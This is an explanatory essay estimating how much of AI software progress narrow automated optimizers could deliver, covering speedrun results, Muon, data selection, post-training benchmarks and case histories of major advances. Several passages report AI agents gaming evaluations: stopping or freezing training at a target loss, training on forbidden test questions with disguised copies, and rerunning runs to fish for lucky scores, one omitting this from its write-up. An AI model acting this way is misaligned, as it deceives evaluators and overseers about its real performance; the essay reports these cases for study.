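The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included stopping as soon as the loss touched the target, and freezing part of the model when the loss came within 0.001 of it. These tricks only help a run reach a particular target loss and would be useless in ordinary training. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading best, a low-level efficiency improvement, and described the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

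Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap in Prime Intellect's test but moved METR's record by only 1.5%. The results are compatible because Prime Intellect started its agents well behind the human record, where known ideas were enough to make progress, while METR started them at the record, where any further gain had to come from something new to the contest. Reach depends more on gains beyond the record. However, METR did not test Fable 5, which closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's test, so METR's horizons are probably too low for current models.

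### What Muon shows about larger models

A speedrun improvement speeds up AI progress only if it also works in large models. Muon, which set the speedrun's third record, is the best example of one that does.

AdamW adjusts the update to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. An update pushes a matrix in many directions, some much more strongly than others, and Muon evens out their strengths so that the weak directions count too. It does this by applying a simple formula several times. One version in Prime Intellect's published code is

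p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

where x is the strength of one direction, scaled so that none is above 1. A direction that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.199, 0.385, 0.689, 0.965 and then 1.000. A direction that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.996 and then 1.000. After five rounds the two are equal, although one began eight times as strong. The program never needs to work out what the directions are, because it can apply the formula to the whole matrix using multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly.

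A narrow optimizer can easily search for better numbers to put in this formula. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, Kimi K3 found a set that brought nearly every strength to within 0.1% of 1 in a simulation, where the usual set left them between 0.68 and 1.13. When the new set was used in training, the loss was slightly worse, at 3.2890 instead of 3.2868. The search had optimized a measure that had little effect on the model's performance. It also could only begin after a person had thought of evening out the strengths.

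METR notes that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used Muon. They risked expensive training runs on it, which is stronger evidence that it works than any small test. But this doesn't show how much compute Muon saved them. The saving may have been modest, since Wen and colleagues found that new update rules lose much of their advantage in larger models.

Evidence for the other 76 records is thinner. In the comparison that Willison quotes, Karpathy says many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun's code. Those ideas therefore work in a second project, but it also trains small models. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a review of the 2025 records, warns that not everything will generalize to larger scales. A 1.43-minute record run on eight H100s uses less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is over ten million times as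 large. The speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' changes to settings would be less useful for other models than the changes to architecture and systems that people often submit.

Whether an improvement transfers to a large training run matters much more than the cost of finding it. For a developer about to spend $100 million on a run, an improvement that really saves 1% is worth $1 million, or 400 times METR's price for 1% in the speedrun, so even the inefficient agents are well worth their cost. The developer's difficulty is finding out which of the agents' improvements will still help in the large run.

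### Low and high estimates

For architecture details, update rules and training settings, a reach of **25% to 80%** seems reasonable. The low figure is roughly half the 44% of recent speedrun progress that must have come from imported and adapted ideas, because the maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of the agents' speedup. The high figure is close to the share of the gap that Fable 5 closed and somewhat below the 89% from shallow and moderate changes. It depends on people continuing to supply ideas to import and on most of the gains carrying over to large models. Stronger models have appeared since August 2026, and evidence that they can improve a heavily tuned record much further would support the high end.

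When software improves 3× a year, effective compute doubles roughly four times a year. Refinements to the model recipe supply 0.23 to 0.38 of a doubling, or 6% to 10% of total progress. The part within reach of narrow optimizers is about **1.5% to 8%** of the total. Magic's results suggest that refinements may now matter more than before. If they supplied half of all software progress, the part within reach would be 5% to 16% of total progress.

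## Judging the reach in training data and post-training

Most speedrun work doesn't change the training text, but better text may help more than a better recipe. In the experiments that combined yearly recipes with yearly datasets, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer recipes gave 3.7×. A developer can improve its data by selecting the best existing data or producing new data, and a narrow optimizer can do much more of the selecting than the producing.

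### Selecting data by search

A developer searching for better web text writes a filter, trains a small model on the text that passes, scores the model, and changes the filter. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a public contest around this loop. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the training code for each model size, so only the data could vary. Contestants choose a subset, train a model on it, and score the model on 53 tests.

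The team began with 416 experiments of its own. Extracting text from raw web pages, instead of using Common Crawl's extracted text, raised the average on 22 core tests by at least 2.5 points. Simple rules then removed spam, and another program removed duplicates. The most important step used a small classifier that had learned to tell examples of good text from random web pages. It scored every document, and the team kept the best. Depending on the details of the classifier, a language model with 7 billion parameters scored from 35% to 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Experiments were a better guide to good data than human ratings of text quality, which helped little.

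The smallest proxy run in the contest takes 26 hours on one H100 chip and the largest takes 7,300, so testing a thousand filters at the smallest size takes about as much chip time as 3.6 of the largest runs. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at several model sizes. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. These results are encouraging, but the ten datasets differed a lot. Late in a search, the remaining candidates are nearly equal, so a small model can easily rank them wrongly.

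### What automated searches have found

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave the whole loop to language-model agents. The agents wrote programs that selected about 2.6% of ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token collection that Nvidia had already filtered. Each program could use features such as a document's length, topic, predictability and variety of wording. The system scored each program by training four copies of a small model on a sample of the selected text, for about ten minutes each. The agents tried 1,200 programs.

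The researchers then compared the best programs with filters designed by people. One of these, RegMix, trains small models on 128 random mixtures of 24 topics, fits a curve that predicts the loss from the topic weights, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

| Selection method | Loss at 125 million parameters | Loss at 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best program, searched on loss | 0.9475 | 0.7065 |
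| Random sample | 0.9484 | 0.7055 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.7124 |
| Predictability filter | 0.9605 | 0.7267 |
| DataComp-LM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.7499 |

The agents and random sampling both beat every human-designed filter. The agents' lead over a random sample was about 0.1% in the small model and was gone at 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, the agents' programs scored slightly higher than the random sample on the 22 core tests, but the difference was not statistically significant.

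This is partly because ClimbMix was already well filtered. The test also favours random sampling, because Meng and colleagues measured the loss on text from ClimbMix itself, which a random sample resembles more closely than any filtered one does. On the core tests, which use other material, the DataComp-LM classifier did about as well as random sampling in the small model and only moderately worse in the large one.

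Choosing a different dataset made a much bigger difference than searching within one. Moving nanochat from an older dataset to ClimbMix cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 27%, a 1.37× speedup. Nvidia's researchers designed ClimbMix's pipeline, which groups documents into clusters, scores them with a model and adjusts how much of each cluster to include.

Automated search looks more useful on rougher text. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) describes a system that inspects samples from each category of web text, proposes a way to clean them, checks the result and tries again. Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.13 on 18 tests after training on the cleaned text, about four points higher than with the raw text and 1.7 points higher than with the DataComp-LM dataset. This is good evidence that a program can do the cleaning work that people used to do category by category.

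### How much selection can still deliver

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data look like things automated researchers could find by training models on different versions of the data and comparing the results. The DataComp-LM experiments fit that description well.

But past gains may be hard to repeat, because selection draws on a finite stock of text. Nearly all the datasets in the yearly comparison are selections from Common Crawl. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of their pool. To train on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to repeat that set about four times or add lower-quality text. Mohri and colleagues found that filtering also helps large models less than small ones, so a search that relies on small proxy models will tend to filter too strictly.

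The choice of tests also shapes what counts as good data. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the DataComp-LM classifier was trained on synthetic instructions with answers and on popular explanations from Reddit. It therefore favours text written as questions and answers, which is also the form of many of the tests. Some of the resulting gain probably comes from practice at the format. In the yearly comparison, a varied collection that included computer code, court opinions and medical papers did worse than plain web pages, but the tests contained mostly general questions in English. An optimizer given those tests would remove the code, which a developer building a programming assistant would want to keep.

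### Data that someone has to produce

No filter can find examples of a skill that nobody has written down. The web contains many finished financial models but few records of how an analyst built one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build such models as training examples. Other companies build task environments, simulated workplaces where an AI model can act and a program can check the outcome. The startup Mechanize makes them from real software systems.

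A narrow optimizer can generate more checkable tasks once the first ones exist. Suppose a program has 200 functions, each with its own automatic tests. The optimizer can delete one function at a time and ask a model to restore it, which gives 200 checkable tasks without any new expert work. It can also discard tasks that a model always or never solves. But it needs those tests to start with. For a legal memo or a research plan, an expert has to decide what a good result looks like, and a language model grading in the expert's place can be fooled.

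Tools can also get more out of data that a developer already owns. *CurateEvo* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent's failures on practice tasks to rewrite the code that turns a fixed collection of raw data into training examples. It beat earlier curation methods by about three points on average. Since the raw data didn't change, the improvement came from using it better, and the system produced no new expertise.

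### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which needs no answers to copy.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common method called GRPO, training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, before GRPO rescales these differences. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model currently solves only some of the time.

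People invented this way of training models to reason, but much of the work that follows is search. A developer has to choose the mix of problems, the number of attempts and the learning rate, and can score each choice by testing the finished model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring one proposal this way takes a full training run, and describes a system that uses a second model to predict the gain and corrects the predictions with a few real runs. This takes much less compute, but the scores are less reliable.

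### How well agents can post-train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do the whole job of post-training. Each agent received a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip, but no training code or data. The study used four base models with up to 4 billion parameters and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, writing and health advice.

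Claude Opus 4.6 did best in early 2026, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The official versions of the same models, post-trained by their developers, averaged 51.1%. The base models scored 7.5% before post-training, so Opus seems to have closed about a third of the gap. But the base models often failed only because they put their answers in the wrong format. When they saw a few solved examples first, they scored 18.1% without any post-training. Opus closed only 15% of the gap between that score and the official versions' average.

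*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results on the same test:

| System | Score | Share of gap closed, from 18.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 55% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 63% |
| Official versions | 51.1% | 100% |

That is fast progress for less than a year. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company's launch announcement, reports 50.3% for Sol on a variant, PostTrainBench Lite. This is close to the official versions' 51.1% only by coincidence, because the two figures come from different tests. GPT-5.5 scored 38.8% on the Lite variant and only 27.2% on the standard one.

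Much of the recent gain came from guidance that people built into the systems. Most agents in the original test chose supervised fine-tuning and kept adjusting it. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of its tasks. TrainExplorer addresses this by giving its agents a library of over 300 research papers, which they use to list strategies before starting. The agents then change one component at a time so they can tell which change helped. The underlying model, GLM-5.2, scored 31.7% in an ordinary coding agent and 39.0% in TrainExplorer. *AutoTrainess* (2026) describes a similar approach that packages human training experience as reusable skills, which raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0% to 26.9%.

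Agents can beat the official versions of models on a single narrow skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's models to score 89% on a tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's version also had to chat, write and follow safety rules, while the agent could sacrifice everything else. Post-training a commercial model means improving many skills without damaging others, which PostTrainBench does not measure.

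### Agents that trained on the test

Some agents raised their scores by training on the test questions, which the rules forbade. Rank and colleagues had a language model audit each run's code and data, and assigned the untrained model's score to any run that broke the rules. In one set of agents, the auditor flagged 23 cases of test material in the training data. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs.

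Some cases were blatant, such as MiniMax M2.5 loading all 448 questions of a science test and repeating them ten times, with a code comment that the aim was to overfit. Other cases were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and added a suffix to the function names, which made them look new. GPT-5.1 Codex Max may have made an honest mistake on the tool-use test, because the public dataset labels the test questions as training data.

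In another case, Opus 4.6 looked up which test questions the model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. CurateEvo does almost the same thing, but legitimately, because it uses practice tasks that are separate from the final test. People have to make sure that the final test stays hidden from the optimizer. The auditor may also have missed some cases, so even the corrected scores could be slightly too high.

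### GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna

At the GPT-5.6 launch in July 2026, OpenAI said that its largest new model, Sol, had post-trained Luna, a smaller commercial model, on its own. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher wrote a short prompt telling Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running.

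Two days later, OpenAI employee Jason Liu explained that Sol had adapted a training configuration to a smaller model and run it, but had not invented a training recipe. Most of the configuration came from Sol's own post-training. People had therefore supplied the goal, the pretrained model, the script and most of the settings. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two senior researchers perhaps two more weeks.

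Saving two weeks is useful, and because OpenAI went on to sell the product, this is better evidence of practical value than a test with small models. But it is evidence only about adapting and running a recipe. OpenAI has not said how many settings Sol compared or whether Luna is better than it would have been with people in charge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

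### Would a shortage of data stop automated progress?

In a September 2026 article, Forethought argues that data limits will slow automated AI research but not stop it from accelerating. The scenario is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems as capable as human researchers improve their own software faster and faster.

Faster research does not require more text, because software progress lowers the amount of data a model needs and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. The same is true for narrow optimizers, which can test a thousand filters or learning rates on one collection of text.

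Data quality is a bigger problem. Today, developers improve data by filtering out poor text or paying experts to show their skills, and both methods stop working once a model is better than the best people. AI systems would then have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, and because a model that thinks for longer can produce better work for models to learn from.

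Newly invented methods cause a further delay, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. A method that an AI system invented last week has no such literature, so the next model will be worse at using it until someone generates enough examples.

Forethought expects these problems to make every stage harder by roughly the same amount, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the total time. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates.

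The conclusion depends on the delay staying proportional. If the first improvement takes no extra time, the second takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, and the third takes 2.25 times as long, then each takes 12 months and the acceleration disappears. Delays could grow like this if harder skills take longer to check. A program can mark a mathematics answer in a second, but a research project may need months before anyone knows whether it worked. Forethought points out that data in many areas has already come close to the best human level, possibly without any slowdown. The absence of a slowdown would be encouraging, but the clearest examples are likely to be programming and mathematics, where checking is unusually quick.

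Even if Forethought is right, its argument does little to support a high estimate for narrow optimizers. The solutions it relies on, such as learning methods that need far less data, would come from AI systems capable of open-ended invention. A tool that only selects among existing examples would still be limited to the human level. Forethought also accepts that data shortages might significantly delay when AI systems match human researchers, and until then developers would depend more on narrow tools.

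### Low and high estimates

For selecting existing data, a reach of **30% to 80%** seems reasonable. The high figure is based on Greenblatt's point and leaves a fifth of the gains to human choices, such as which skills to test. The low figure reflects the tiny gains on ClimbMix and the filters that stop helping in larger models. Both figures are judgements, because nobody has compared people and agents on data selection at the scale of a frontier model.

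For producing new data, the range is **5% to 30%**. The low end assumes tools only make variations of tasks that already have automatic tests. The high end assumes they can do this across most of programming and mathematics, and that such tasks supply a large part of the gains from new data.

For post-training, the range is **15% to 60%**. The high figure is close to the 63% of the gap that TrainExplorer closed overall, but on competition mathematics it closed only about 26%. The low figure is roughly half of that 26%, because the agents were catching up with known results using published methods, and some of their gains would add nothing to the best existing recipe. PostTrainBench agents also chose their own training data, so an estimate has to count that part of the gain only once, under either data or post-training.

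The two data ranges are far apart, so the reach for data as a whole depends on how much of the yearly gain comes from selection. If half of it does, the reach would be 18% to 55%. The yearly comparison of datasets measured almost only selection, but leading developers now spend heavily on expert examples and task environments, so the true figure for current models may be in the lower half of that range.

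## Judging how much needs new ideas

Someone had to think of training language models with reinforcement learning before any tool could tune the number of attempts or the mix of problems. Such first steps require open-ended invention, which means finding a new method when nobody has specified which candidates to search or which metric to use. The estimates for kernels, training recipes and data mostly leave out this kind of invention.

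Three advances did much to shape today's models: the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Their histories help show which parts of the work were search and which ideas had to come first.

### The Transformer was easy to test but hard to propose

Before 2017, the best-known translation systems used recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. From 2014 on, researchers added attention to let these networks look back at particular words, but nearly everyone kept the recurrence. Jakob Uszkoreit, a researcher at Google, proposed dropping it and relying on attention alone. This went against conventional wisdom, and even his father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical.

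*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) lists what each member of its eight-person team did. Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention they used, and Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". A narrow optimizer could now do much of that tuning, but only after someone had suggested which kind of model to vary.

The team could argue for the design without running experiments. A recurrent layer processes a 50-word sentence in 50 consecutive steps, and information from the first word has to pass through all of them to reach the last. An attention layer links any two words directly and processes all the words at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel. It also needs less arithmetic for short texts. With n words and d numbers to represent each word, attention takes about n²d operations and recurrence about nd². For n = 50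 and d = 512, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence.

Once the Transformer existed, a program could measure the improvement, because translation already had an automatic score, BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with human versions. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 from English into German, while the best earlier system scored 26.4 and took about 23 times as much training compute. The smaller Transformer trained in 12 hours on eight chips, or 96 chip-hours, which is about what AlphaEvolve can use to score a single candidate. So a small run was enough to show the gain automatically, but nobody had a search that included the right candidate.

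Google was running an architecture search at the time, which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le described in late 2016 in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Among other things, their system designed recurrent cells, the units that update a network's running summary, and one beat the LSTM on a standard language test. But every candidate in that part of the search was a recurrent cell, so it could not have found the Transformer however long it ran.

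Other parts of the Transformer were well suited to a search. Attention compares two words by multiplying their lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. If each list has 64 random entries with a variance of 1, the sums have a standard deviation of √64, or 8. Sums that large make the model put nearly all its attention on one word, which slows learning, so Vaswani and colleagues divided them by 8. They found this number by reasoning, but a program trying different constants could have found it too.

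### The Chinchilla rule was close to a sweep

Under the earlier Kaplan rule, from researchers at OpenAI, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers followed this rule and trained models of very different sizes on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training over 400 models at DeepMind. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes with each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at some middle size. They then fitted a line through the nine best sizes and found

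model size ∝ C^0.49

tokens ∝ C^0.51

where C is training compute. With ten times as much compute, both should grow by a factor of about 3.

The rule implied that Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text for the same compute budget. This was a long extrapolation, because Gopher had used 192 times as much compute as the largest budget in that analysis. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU.

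This work didn't require a new kind of model or a new metric. The search covered two numbers, and a program could have launched the runs, found the minimum at each budget and fitted the line. But the work took a lot of compute. A single run at the largest of the nine budgets took about 0.5% of the compute used to train Gopher, and the final test took as much as Gopher did.

Someone also had to doubt the accepted rule, which had come from a similar sweep using the same metric. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study went wrong because it used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the disagreement to other causes, including uncounted operations in the model's last layer, an unsuitable warm-up period and poor tuning of small models. An independent study also arrived at the Chinchilla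 rule without lowering the learning rate during training, which counts against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

So a sweep can produce the right rule even if the people running it are partly wrong about why it works. But a badly designed sweep can produce a precise wrong answer, and researchers can't detect the mistake from the scores alone.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that other teams have since found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, although the best ratio depends on data quality. The goal has also changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text because they are cheaper to run. An optimizer can also find the best size for that goal, but only if someone includes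 running costs in the score.

### Reasoning training changed what the search was over

By 2022, researchers knew that language models did better on math problems when they wrote out their steps. That year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues described STaR, a method in which a model writes solutions and then trains on the ones that reach the right answer. OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for a similar model, R1, in January 2025.

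In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a required format. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Scoring answers by whether they were correct was not new, since textbooks have always had answers at the back. Developers had mostly been looking for better examples of reasoning to train on. People then invented a propose-and-score loop, in which the model produced its own reasoning and training reinforced whatever led to correct answers. A tool that only looked for better textbook solutions would not have found this method.

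Testing the idea too early could also have led to the wrong conclusion. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If a weak model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.08% chance of containing a success, compared with 83% for a stronger model that solves it 20% of the time. A search using small proxy runs would probably have rejected the method, although it works well on larger models.

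DeepSeek also reported that grading each step of a solution and searching through a tree of possible steps had not worked well for its team. Both ideas seemed plausible, so someone had to decide how long to keep trying each one.

| Advance | What people were already searching | Existing metric | What someone had to think of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Mostly recurrent networks with attention added | Translation quality | Removing the recurrent part |
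| Chinchilla rule | Ways to split compute between model size and data | Loss | Repeating an accepted sweep with a better design |
| Reasoning training | Better examples and prompts | Correct answers | Rewarding reasoning that the model wrote itself |

All three advances had a checkable metric before anyone made them, so the lack of one can't explain why the Transformer and reasoning training were hard to find. They were hard to find because researchers had to consider a wider range of candidates and decide which unlikely ones deserved an expensive test.

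### What automated search has found

If the main obstacle is that the search space is too small, a larger one might let a program come up with new ideas. Researchers have tried this for about a decade.

Early results from architecture search were less impressive than they looked, because much of the credit belonged to the people who had designed the search spaces. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared random search with ENAS, a leading method, on a language test and an image test. Random search did at least as well on both. The designers had already filled the search spaces with good components, so a program could find a good network by picking almost at random.

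Later searches at Google started from the Transformer. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from rearranging and replacing its parts. Primer (2021) searched a much wider space, because it could edit a program made of basic mathematical operations. Primer traced most of its gain to two simple changes. One was squared ReLU, which squares the output of the usual ReLU, and the other was a small extra layer that mixes information from neighbouring words. The NanoGPT speedrun and some of Nvidia's language models have used squared ReLU without the rest of the evolved program.

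Lion (2023) came from a search over short programs for updating a model's parameters. For each parameter, it calculates

direction = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

Here g is the current gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the parameter, and m is a running average of past gradients. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction opposite to that sign. It needs less memory than AdamW, which stores two running averages. People simplified the winning program by hand before publishing it. Lion did well on image models, but its gains on language models were smaller, and it has not replaced AdamW.

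The strongest evidence for machine invention is a reinforcement learning rule that Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2025. Under most human-designed rules, an agent predicts a "value", the total reward it can expect from its current situation, and uses that prediction to judge its actions. DeepMind ran a search in which many agents played games using the rule, and the search adjusted the rule to raise their scores. It learned both how to update an agent's behaviour and what some of the agent's predictions should be about.

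*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that the resulting rule matched or beat human-designed ones on several sets of games. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), reported a competitive rule discovered using only toy tasks. People came up with the idea that an agent should predict values, so a program that finds useful predictions without being given their meaning is doing part of what people usually call invention.

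The search didn't take an absurd amount of compute either. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the version trained on 57 Atari games reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. Three agents would use that many steps per game if each learned for the longest period used in the search. Doing the same for language models would be much harder, because each agent's learning period would be a complete reinforcement learning run.

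| Search | What could vary | Reported gain | Cost of the search | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Recurrent cells and image networks | A better cell than the LSTM | 12,800 image networks trained on up to 800 chips | Later searches helped produce popular image models such as EfficientNet |
| Evolved Transformer | The Transformer's parts and their order | Same translation quality as the large Transformer with 38% fewer parameters | Outside estimates of about $1 million or more, which Google considered far too high | Google's Meena chatbot, but few large models since |
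| Primer | Programs built from basic operations | Up to 4× less training compute | Up to 24 TPU-hours per candidate | Mainly squared ReLU |
| Lion | Short update programs | Up to 5× less compute for some image models | About 3,000 TPU-days | An advertising system at Google and a few language models |
| DeepMind's learned rule | Learning targets and some predictions | Matched or beat human-designed rules in games | 34.2 billion game steps | Follow-up research on games and simulated tasks |

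People defined the space and the objective in every one of these searches, and sometimes they needed a theory to do so. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a search through an infinite family of learning rules that share a template. Other researchers had already proved that any rule fitting the template would, in theory, improve an agent, so the program only had to search among those rules.

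Newer systems search a given space more effectively. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, a language model keeps training on the problem it is trying to solve, whereas AlphaEvolve only gives its model new prompts. The newer system set records on almost all the problems its developers tried, including one in kernel writing. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes expert reviewers who said the system's strategy for that kernel was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". All the problems had continuous scores, so even a slight improvement could guide the search. A search gets no such guidance toward a new method that fails completely until every part is right.

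### Rediscovering a recent training method

None of these searches started with only a broad research goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that did. Agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that people had recently published and that the models had not seen.

The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), is called SDPO. In GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same credit or blame, even if only one of them was wrong. SDPO works out which tokens to change by showing the model some feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives its loss as

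loss = sum over tokens of KL(model without feedback ‖ model with feedback)

where KL is a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Training moves the model without feedback towards the version that has seen it.

Suppose a model writes a loop that stops one step too early. At the token where it went wrong, the model gave 70% to the wrong choice and 30% to the right one. With the error message added to its input, it gives them 10% and 90%. The KL term for this token is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9), or about 1.03. The term is zero for tokens where the feedback makes no difference, so the correction falls on the mistake instead of the whole program. Distillation and feedback were both familiar ideas, so the new idea was to use one model as both student and teacher in this way.

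GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, the part that was within the rules achieved only 15% of the gain, apparently by copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its own repeats in its write-up. The speedrun had the same problem with lucky scores, but here people had to read the records to find it.

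These results are weak evidence about creativity alone, because models that had probably seen the answer, or were given it, struggled too. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were released after Epoch AI built the test and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the best score with a partial reimplementation of the method, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's full text. If a model can't reproduce a gain from a description, its failure to invent the method may come partly from poor experimental work. The test also covers only one invention, and the agents' budgets were small compared with those of large developers.

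### Handing agents a whole research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a score to raise, which Epoch AI's test had still provided. The agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given a new kind of data. The two papers' authors then graded the agents' work.

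The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers who ran the study rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, and the paper on personas scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But the agents rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after tests on small, hand-made datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents usually added caveats instead of changing it. The agents left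 more than half of their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues also tested only two questions and did not include the strongest models of late 2026. They add that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-specified scores. If most progress comes from raising such scores, an AI's failure to write a good conference paper matters much less.

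Agents do much better when someone supplies the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas did not help.

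Eight hours is a short time for research, so this doesn't show that agents beat people in general. But the model that failed when given a whole research question could come up with useful methods when it had a clear score that was easy to compute. Models seem to be further along at proposing methods than at judging open questions.

### What mathematics shows

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can invent. AI systems have solved several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the hypothesis. According to that account, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model, which wasn't given a short list of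 techniques to tune.

A proof of a long-open conjecture usually needs a construction or connection that experts had missed. It's therefore no longer plausible that language models can only recombine the options a person lists for them. The ability to find such constructions and connections should carry over to the more mathematical parts of AI research, such as faster algorithms and guarantees for learning rules. It could also help set up new searches, as the proof behind *Discovered Policy Optimisation* did.

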